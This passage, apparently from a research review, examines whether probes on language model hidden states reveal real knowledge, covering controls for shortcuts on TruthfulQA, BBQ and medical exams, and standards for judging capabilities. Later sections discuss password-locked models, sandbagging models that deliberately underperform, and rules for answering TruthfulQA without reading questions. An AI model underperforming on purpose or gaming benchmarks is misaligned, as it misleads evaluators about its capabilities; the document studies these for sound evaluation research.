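*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on random tags comes only from the probe. Its own method reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the paper, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite.

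Random labels are less useful as a control for multiple choice. A probe can memorize random labels for words because the same words appear in training and testing, but the questions in a proper test are new. If each question had a random "correct" option, no probe could predict it for a new question. With four options, control accuracy would be about 25%, and selectivity would be accuracy minus chance. A useful control has to involve something that appears in both training and testing.

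*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has controls of this kind. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state is. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main text did better than probes trained on the shuffled labels, so they had detected more than position. The equivalent for BBQ would be to score the probe separately on questions that the text settles and questions that it leaves open.

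*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, takes high selectivity as a sign that the hidden state encodes the property the probe is meant to detect. High selectivity does count against memorising, but a probe that follows the style of an option could also be highly selective, because a hidden state can encode style.

### Answering TruthfulQA without the question

The knowledge probe scored 76.3% on TruthfulQA in Llama and 80.1% in Qwen. Rules that ignore the question may do almost as well. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) describes two such rules. One eliminates any option that, if true, would make another option true. For example, if Jesus turned water into wine, water can be turned into wine, so the statement about Jesus can't be the only right answer. The other picks the odd one out.

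On a sample of 256 questions, random guessing scores 22.4% and picking the odd one out scores 73%. Combining the rules would in theory score 79.6%, though Turner notes this may be a slight overestimate. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 66.6% when it applied the rules without seeing the questions.

These figures are not directly comparable with the probe's, because Park and colleagues cut longer lists to four options by drawing three wrong ones at random, which leaves fewer paraphrases to eliminate. But their prompts show all the options together, and *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that the rules become usable when the options appear this way. TruthfulQA's developers originally wrote the benchmark for free answers and included many paraphrases among the reference answers to help with grading. Their own multiple-choice version scored the text of each option separately.

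The developers also found that models probably don't use these shortcuts when the prompt has no worked examples. A probe trained on an answer key could therefore learn a rule that the model does not apply. Worked examples may also teach the model such a rule. With 256 worked examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 95.5%, while the best score Turner listed from other sources was 80.8%.

To remove these shortcuts, the developers released a version with one right and one wrong answer per question. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that style still reveals many of the answers. A simple classifier trained on six features of the answer's text, such as its length and the number of negations, told right answers from wrong ones with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the question, compared with 50% for guessing. Leaving out the number of negations lowered this to 62.5%. The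 authors note that "no" is often a sensible reply to a question about a misconception, so this cue overlaps with knowledge.

*Judging by the Cover* also tested whether classifiers trained on TruthfulQA follow stylistic cues, using 131 questions whose false answers are written in the style of true ones. A language model generated the questions, and they were verified by hand. According to the paper's summary page, a classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B scored only 26.7% on them, far below chance. Training it on a subset of TruthfulQA with weaker cues raised the score to 45.0%. The classifier had evidently learned the style of right answers. The same questions could test a knowledge probe. If the probe's lead over the model disappeared or reversed on them, the lead would probably be due to style.

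### Choosing "undetermined" more often

Llama's probe made its largest gain, 29.3 points, on BBQ-Age, where "undetermined" is the right answer to about half the questions. On that test, Llama probably chose "undetermined" about 13% of the time and the probe about 51%. Park and colleagues report these rates only as ranges over two BBQ tests, but the accuracies suggest which figure belongs to which test. If this matching is right, Llama chose another option when "undetermined" was correct on at least 37% of all questions, which would account for almost all of its errors (40.1% of questions).

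The probe chose "undetermined" 51% of the time and had an accuracy of 89.1%, so it must have chosen "undetermined" on about nine in ten of the questions where that was the right answer. It can't have gained by choosing that answer at random, because it would then have got many of the other questions wrong. The hidden state therefore shows fairly well which questions the text leaves open.

The model's logits may show this too. In this invented example, the right answers are "undetermined" and "person 1":

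| Question | Person 1 | Person 2 | Undetermined | Undetermined after adding 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text leaves it open | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| The text points to person 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The model chooses person 1 both times. Adding 1.0 to the logit of "undetermined" corrects the first answer and leaves the second unchanged. An answer key is enough to find this number, and the correction uses no information from the hidden states beyond what the logits contain.

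Park and colleagues put the options in several orders, so adjusting the logits of A, B and C would not have the same effect. The adjustment has to depend on the option's content. A probe could do this if the hidden state encodes which label belongs to "undetermined". It might also use superficial signs that the text does not answer the question, such as a shorter passage.

### Evidence for unused knowledge

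The probes failed to gain on most knowledge tests, which suggests that they do not learn much subject matter from the answer key. Park and colleagues trained the MMLU STEM probes on 10,040 prompts, but the probes gained only 0.2 points over either model. They could still have learned a simple pattern in TruthfulQA or BBQ, because such a pattern would be much easier to learn than science.

The transfer from TruthfulQA to BBQ-Age in Llama is also evidence against a pattern specific to one dataset. But both tests reward refusing to accept a tempting claim, so a general preference for cautious answers could also transfer.

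KAPPA changes the hidden state to match the knowledge probe. Its gains show that the probe's signal can influence the output, but they don't show where that signal came from. If the probe had learned to favor "undetermined", KAPPA would shift the model's answers toward "undetermined" too.

The comparison with contrastive activation addition is more informative because that method also uses the answer key. It raised Llama's accuracy on BBQ-Age from 59.9% to 65.8%, while KAPPA reached 76.8%. So access to the answers does not by itself guarantee the larger gain. However, the older method added one vector at a single layer with a fixed strength of 1, while KAPPA changed six layers and multiplied the knowledge scores by 10.

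The appendices contain several other checks:

- **Option order.** Each letter is correct equally often, so the probe can't gain by learning which letter is usually right.
- **New wrong options.** Park and colleagues drew new wrong options for the TruthfulQA test ten times. KAPPA raised Llama's average accuracy from 56.4% to 73.7%. The right answers stayed the same and the wrong ones came from the same lists, so any difference in style remained.
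- **Less training data.** KAPPA still improved on the model in every setting tested when the probes had only 10% of the training data. For TruthfulQA that is about 220 prompts, which may be enough to learn a preference for answers that start with "No".
- **Random subspaces.** These provide a baseline for the angles between the knowledge and prediction directions, but not for the probe's accuracy.

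Park and colleagues report no control task and no probe trained on the options alone, so their results could reflect knowledge the model has but doesn't use, shortcuts the probe learned from the answer key, or both.

### Baselines for a fair comparison

A fair comparison gives the model the same labelled questions that the probe had, and checks how well a probe does without the right question. Suppose a model scores 60% on a four-option test and a probe scores 80%. The other scores in this table are also invented:

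| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model without labelled questions | 60% |
| Probe | 80% |
| Model with recalibrated logits | 70% |
| Model with worked examples in the prompt | 74% |
| Model after light fine-tuning | 83% |
| Probe trained on the options alone | 50% |
| Original probe with mismatched questions | 27% |

To recalibrate the logits, researchers train a linear classifier with only 20 parameters on the four label logits. If an option such as "undetermined" recurs, they add an adjustment for it. In the example, recalibration removes half of the probe's 20-point lead. The remaining 10 points are a better estimate of how much the probe gains from information in the hidden state that is missing from the label logits.

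Worked examples reduce the probe's lead to 6 points. They let the model learn what kind of answer counts as correct without changing its weights. Light fine-tuning changes some weights, and here it beats the probe. Because fine-tuning can teach new facts as well as the format, researchers should use no more labelled questions for it than they used to train the probe.

The probe trained on the options alone shows how much an answer key can reveal about the options. As with models, subtracting its 50% from the original probe's 80% could understate how much that probe uses the question. Researchers can instead split the questions by whether the options-only probe gets them right:

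| 100 questions | Model right | Probe right | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 that the options-only probe gets right | 36 | 48 | 12 |
| 50 that it gets wrong | 24 | 32 | 8 |
| All | 60 | 80 | 20 |

Twelve of the 20 extra correct answers come from questions that can be answered from the options alone, so shortcuts could explain them. Shortcuts are a less likely explanation for the other eight, because the options-only probe got those questions wrong.

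For the mismatched test, researchers keep the original probe and replace each question with one from another item. The probe scores 27%, so it rarely picks the correct option for the original question unless it is given that question. If the score had stayed near 80%, the probe would hardly depend on the question.

### A medical exam with frozen models

Mantha (2026), in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, a preprint from the company Antz.ai, reports several controls of this kind. Mantha ran each question and each option separately through language models, without changing the models' weights, and took the hidden states. Two small networks then converted the hidden states into new vectors, and the method chose the option whose vector was most similar to the question's.

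Mantha trained these networks on 134,416 questions from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions, and tested them on 3,842 others.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| Option most often correct in training, question ignored | 28.1% |
| Hidden states of Qwen3 8B, no trained networks | 34.0% |
| Trained networks on Qwen3.5 0.8B | 41.7% |
| Trained networks on Granite 4.2 3B | 42.5% |
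| Trained networks on Qwen3 8B | 46.0% |

When Mantha paired questions with options from other questions, accuracy fell to an average of 24.2% over 44 validation runs. The trained networks therefore used the questions and did not just favour common answers.

Qwen3 8B's hidden states already gave accuracy 9 points above chance before any training on the exam. Training added 12 points, either by extracting more of what the model had encoded or by teaching the networks some medicine. The networks for Qwen3 8B have 60.8 million weights, thousands of times as many as Park and colleagues' probes, so they could have learned a good deal of medicine.

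Some evidence suggests that the networks learned from the training answers. Changes to the method raised Granite's accuracy by 18.6 points on validation questions but by only 9.4 points on test questions. The validation questions came from the same pool as the training questions, and answers in that pool often repeat. However, the test set also has many more dentistry questions (29.4% compared with 4.1%), so repeated answers may not explain the whole difference.

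Mantha's probe scores also depended on how the hidden states were extracted. For Granite, wrapping each text in a prompt that asked for a one-word summary raised validation accuracy from 37.5% to 50.1%. Lowering the learning rate with the plain text raised it to 45.3%. A low probe score may therefore reflect a poor prompt or poor training settings rather than missing information.

Mantha did not measure how well the language models answer the same questions by giving a letter, so the study can't show whether the networks recovered answers the models would have missed. The study also has no control with random labels.

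### Probes that detect wrong answers

If probes find a general sign of correctness, a probe trained on one task should work on others. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) tested this on ten datasets with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered in their own words, and the probes predicted whether each answer was right. The probes worked best at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

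The table compares the probes with the best method that used only output probabilities or the model's own judgement of its answer. The measure, AUC, is the chance that a method scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Mistral 7B Instruct, best other method | Probe | Llama 3 8B Instruct, best other method | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
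| Winobias (gender stereotypes) | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Math | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The probe's lead is largest on the stereotype test, much as it was on BBQ in Llama. A probe trained on such a test could learn which kinds of sentence the model usually gets wrong, without detecting the right answer for each sentence.

Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other datasets. Most AUC values were above 0.5, but few were higher than those from the output logits. When a probe's scores pointed the wrong way on a new dataset, the researchers flipped the AUC, for example from 0.4 to 0.6, to include signals that reverse between tasks. This inflated the probes' results, because none could fall below 0.5.

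Probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts or using common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of truthfulness, each tied to a skill. The limited transfer Park and colleagues found fits this view, but a probe that had learned a shortcut specific to one dataset would also fail to transfer. So if a probe transfers between two tests of factual recall with different kinds of questions, that is stronger evidence for a real signal than failure to transfer between unrelated tests is against one.

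In a further experiment, the models answered each question 30 times and the probe picked one of the answers. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, including ones that Mistral usually got wrong but sometimes got right. The probe could not succeed just by recognising easy questions, because it was choosing among answers to the same question.

The probe still had an advantage over the alternatives (the model's default answer, a random choice and a majority vote) because only the probe used the answer key. Comparing it with a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the question and answer text would show how much of the gain depends on the model's hidden states.

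## Should an answer decoded by a probe count as something the model can do?

A probe can show that a model contains the information needed for an answer, but not that the model will ever give that answer. Whether a decoded answer should count depends on what "can do" means and how people will use the score.

There are three main standards for judging what a model can do or knows. Under the prompting standard, a model can do a task if it succeeds with a suitable prompt. Under the ranking standard, it knows an answer if scores computed from its internal states rank right answers above wrong ones. Under the small-change standard, a decoded answer counts only if a small change to the model makes the model output it.

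### Success with a suitable prompt

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt makes the model exhibit it. A reasonable prompt must not supply the capability. In a test of translating French words, for example, the prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary.

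The best argument for this standard is that models often fail for reasons unrelated to the ability in question. For example, a model that knows what air is made of may answer incorrectly because the answer labels are unfamiliar. A fair comparison may therefore need a different prompt for each model.

A model can also succeed by accident. If it always outputs B, it gets the atmosphere question right whenever nitrogen is option B. A stricter version of the standard, adapted from philosophical work on human abilities, counts only outputs that are best understood as attempts at the task. Evaluators can check this with edits like those in a contrast set. The answer should change when an edit makes another option right and stay the same when an edit changes only the wording. "Attempt" here describes this pattern and does not imply that the model has intentions.

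This standard makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because an untried prompt might still work. Under it, a decoded answer is also not itself evidence of a capability, though it is a good reason to look for a better prompt.

### Right answers ranked above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by ranking. For each question, they compare every right answer with every plausible wrong one:

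*K* = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

They then average *K* over different wordings of the question. If every pair is in the right order for every wording, knowledge is perfect and *K** is 1. An external scorer uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal scorer can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal scorer gives a significantly higher average *K* than every external one.

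The argument for this definition is that a single written answer is poor evidence of knowledge. The answer can change with the wording of the question, and a model may write a wrong answer even when it assigns a higher probability to a right one. Ranking many candidates avoids these problems, and the same formula works for both outputs and hidden states.

One of the paper's example questions for Gemma 2 9B is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The question is harder than it looks because B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs.

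| Answer | Right? | Probability of the text | Probability that the model judges it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

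Text probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW" and puts "Volvo Buses" last, so it orders three of the eight pairs correctly. For the next column, the researchers showed the model one answer at a time and asked whether it was correct. This method orders five pairs correctly: "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", which doesn't count, while "Volvo" ranks above two. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly.

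However, the probe scores both right answers below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject all six answers. *K* doesn't reflect this because it measures only the order of the scores.

### How large the gap is

Gekhman and colleagues tested the instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions without options. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, all of which are hard to guess. The procedure was as follows:

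1. Take the model's default answer and sample 1,000 more.
2. Add the reference answer if the model did not produce it, which happened on 64% of the questions.
3. Have another model, Qwen 2.5 14B, mark each answer right or wrong.
4. Score the answers with a linear probe and with three external methods: the probability of the text, the same probability corrected for length, and the model's own judgement of the answer.

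The probe gave a higher average *K* than any external method in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40% (for example, a rise from 0.50 to 0.70), but it ranged from 57% for Gemma to 14% for Llama. Llama's gap was small because its judgements of answers were much more accurate than its text probabilities, which means it could often recognise an answer that it was unlikely to write.

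As in other comparisons of this kind, only the probe was trained on labelled answers. The definition also requires an internal scorer to beat every possible external one, but the researchers tested only three. A classifier trained on the output probabilities might close some of the gap, though a better probe might widen it. The researchers claim only that hidden knowledge exists, not that they measured all of it.

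The design does exclude some shortcuts. The probe cannot succeed by recognising easy questions, because *K* compares answers to the same question. The model also generated most of the wrong answers, so they are harder to rule out than random names would be.

### Answers that the model almost never writes

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the reference answer was added to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer on 9% of the questions, although the model had never written it. The figure fell to 7.2% under a stricter count, which also required that no other right answer appeared and that the reference answer had a probability below 1%.

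The probe's training data makes this result more convincing. The right answers in that data were the model's default answers, and the wrong ones came from sampling that favoured unusual responses. If the probe had only learned to detect what the model was likely to write, it would have ranked these reference answers near the bottom.

Most of this knowledge is of little use to someone who needs an answer. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the missing reference answers to the candidates raised it to 32.0%, but that requires already having the right answer. Multiple-choice tests do include the right answer among the options, so the ranking standard is close to what they measure, which is recognition.

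### Could a better prompt reach the same facts?

Some of what probes find may also be available through prompting. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this on 13 models without looking at hidden states. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears. If the model could supply the answer, they counted the fact as encoded, or stored in the model. They counted a fact as known only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it. Two of these reversed the direction, for example by asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

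GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without written reasoning, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts. Reasoning first let models built for reasoning recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, but at most 20% of those they had not encoded.

Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. A model that passed each test 93% of the time, independently of the others, would count as encoding 99.5% of the facts but knowing only 75%.

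Almost all the models also did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but none did clearly worse on them in multiple choice. This again suggests that models recognise answers they cannot recall.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge which seems to exist only in hidden states may just need the right context. If so, the prompting and ranking standards would often agree. But the researchers did not run probes on the same facts, so the overlap between the two standards is unknown. Their prompts also use article text that stops just before the fact being tested. This is reasonable by Greenblatt and colleagues' definition because the text does not contain the answer, but it is unusual because few users would have such an article.

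### A cheap change that brings out the answer

Under one standard, a decoded answer counts as something the model can do only if a small change makes the model output it. The change must use few labelled examples, little computation or few altered weights, so that it cannot contain the answers to new questions. If the model then answers those questions correctly, most of the knowledge must have been in the model already. KAPPA, which adjusts the hidden state to match a probe, is one such change.

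Another method moves information within the network. *Before the Word* (2026) describes a study by Biran and colleagues (2024) of questions that require two steps, such as finding a person and then a fact about that person. Copying a later hidden state back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of the model's wrong answers. The copied state comes from the model itself, so it adds no outside facts. However, using the method on new questions would require a way to choose the layers without knowing the answers.

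A hint can also be an easy change to make. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test that supplies the first token of an answer and lets the model complete it. As a control, the test also supplies wrong first tokens that are as likely as the correct one and suit the same type of answer. The test cannot work with lettered options, because the first token is the whole answer.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a small change to the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) measures the size of a change by the share of trainable weights that fine-tuning updates. In Gemma 3 27B, the trainable weights were in an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. Updating 5% of them made Gemma express distress about as strongly as updating all of them. The researchers had to update at least 25% to make it answer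 English questions in Greek or mention birds in almost every sentence, habits they had no reason to expect in the model.

The difference suggests that the tendency to express distress was already easy to bring out. But Gemma can presumably write Greek when prompted, so a larger change does not mean that the ability was missing. There is also no obvious cutoff between 5% and 25%. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives formal definitions for telling whether fine-tuning brings out an existing capability or teaches a new one.

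Another problem with the small-change standard is that the smallest change may be to connect the probe to the model's output. Every answer that a linear probe can decode would then count, and the standard would become the same as the ranking standard. One reply is that the combination of model and probe can give the answer, not the model alone. That distinction is sensible, but the combination matters more in some uses.

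### The standards applied to three cases

The table shows how each standard treats three situations from earlier research.

| Case | Prompting standard | Ranking standard | Cheap-change standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails only at connecting options with letters | It can answer the question, but not in the labelled format | It knows the answer | It knows the answer if a little training on letters corrects the error |
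| The probe has learned a habit of the dataset | Does not count | May count by mistake | May count by mistake |
| The answer is decodable but does not affect the output | Does not count | Counts | Counts only if a change makes the model use it |

A binding failure can be detected without a probe. Suppose the label logits in the atmosphere question rank nitrogen second, behind oxygen. Nitrogen beats two of the three wrong options, so *K* is 2/3. If text scoring ranks nitrogen first, *K* is 1. Text scoring is an external method, so the knowledge is not hidden under Gekhman and colleagues' definition, even though the model answers incorrectly in the labelled format.

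Fine-tuning the model on lettered questions about colours would be a good test of the small-change standard here, because these questions would teach it to link answers to letters but teach it no science. If its MMLU score then rose from 26% to 40%, most of the gain would have to come from knowledge it already had or from better use of the options.

Dataset patterns are the most serious problem for the ranking standard. Gekhman and colleagues require that researchers not train a scorer on the facts they test, but the scorer can still learn a pattern that many questions share, such as right answers that begin with "No". The easy-change standard has the same weakness, because an intervention can raise the score by making the model's answers follow the pattern. Both standards therefore need controls for such patterns.

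The signal that Wong and colleagues decoded after the last option identifies the right answer but hardly affects which letter the model outputs. Under the ranking standard, this counts as the model knowing the answer at that point. The signal doesn't count under the prompting standard, but the model may still get credit because it answers correctly by another route.

### Fine-tuning as a yardstick

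Fine-tuning is the most common way to change a model with little effort, and Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well it reveals abilities a model does not show. They created password-locked models, which perform well if the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a weaker model. Because the researchers hid the ability themselves, they knew how much there was to recover. They then fine-tuned the models without the password.

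On tasks with long responses, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, it took a few hundred examples. The researchers suggest this is because a single letter contains less information than a full response and is easier to memorise. A developer who fine-tunes on 20 multiple-choice questions and sees no improvement has therefore learned very little about whether the model has hidden performance.

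Training on MMLU questions from one group of subjects often recovered performance on the others too, to varying degrees. This is good evidence that fine-tuning brought out an existing ability, since history questions cannot teach a model physics. But training on subjects that the researchers had not locked was not very effective. Fine-tuning a model on harmless questions may therefore fail to bring out its ability to answer hazardous ones.

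The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. When they came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed it but often stayed far below their own performance with the password. Adding more demonstrations did not close this gap.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of demonstrating them. It recovered most of the ability to write and criticise code, but did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated one that was very bad at it. A reward can strengthen only answers that the model sometimes gives, so it would be very hard to bring out the facts Gekhman and colleagues' models never wrote in 1,000 attempts. In multiple choice, a model will sometimes guess the right letter, but rewarding lucky guesses makes training less efficient.

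These results come from artificial 7-billion-parameter models, whose hidden skills may be unusually easy to recover. In a toy task, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that skills may be even harder to recover from models that deliberately underperform for reasons of their own.

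Fine-tuning can also make knowledge harder to see. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines questions that a base model answered correctly and its fine-tuned version got wrong. Most of the apparent recall failures were mismatches in format or length, not wrong names. A lower score after fine-tuning is therefore only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

Probes and fine-tuning both learn from labelled examples, so either can pick up shortcuts. A probe takes less compute and leaves the model unchanged, but it usually reads one layer at one position. Fine-tuning can use the whole network and can lead a model to write out its reasoning. This matters for questions that need several steps, such as the school mathematics problems on which Qwen 2.5 7B's free answers were far better than its probe's. Fine-tuning also produces answers people can use, while a multiple-choice probe can only select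 from a list.

### Ranking products and ruling out a hazard

For someone choosing between products, the output is what matters. Suppose Model X answers 80% of questions correctly and a probe decodes the correct answer to 82%, while Model Y answers 74% correctly and a probe decodes 88%. Model X is the better choice for a customer who will use the model as it is. The probe result is more useful to the developer of Model Y, who has a reason to try other prompts or further training.

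When a developer wants to show that a model lacks hazardous knowledge, an answer that a probe can decode is a warning even if the model never gives it. If the developer releases the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model or attach a probe to it. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their definition of possessing a capability leaves out abilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out, so it is too narrow for this purpose. If users can only send prompts, the prompting standard is closer to the actual risk, although a prompt that nobody has tried may still work. Gekhman and colleagues also warn that knowledge a model hasn't expressed could surface unexpectedly.

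Decoding correct answers with a probe can warn of a dangerous capability but doesn't prove it, because the probe may have learned which options look right. This is a real concern on WMDP-Bio, where choosing the longest option scores well above chance. Even a model that recognises the right step in a laboratory procedure may be unable to write the whole procedure. The next step should be to test the probe on questions where shortcuts such as option length don't work, then fine-tune the model and see whether it can produce the information in free-form answers.

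A model may still have knowledge that a probe fails to find. The information may be at another layer or position, be encoded in a form that a linear probe cannot decode, or appear only after the model has written out several steps. Failed fine-tuning is also inconclusive if the examples were few or poor. Developers can make a better case that the knowledge is absent by trying several methods, with at least as much effort as a likely attacker could put in.

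Researchers can also compare the model with one known to lack the knowledge, such as the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data. If both models need the same number of fine-tuning examples to reach the same score, fine-tuning is probably teaching the material to both. If the model under test needs far fewer, it probably already knew much of the material.
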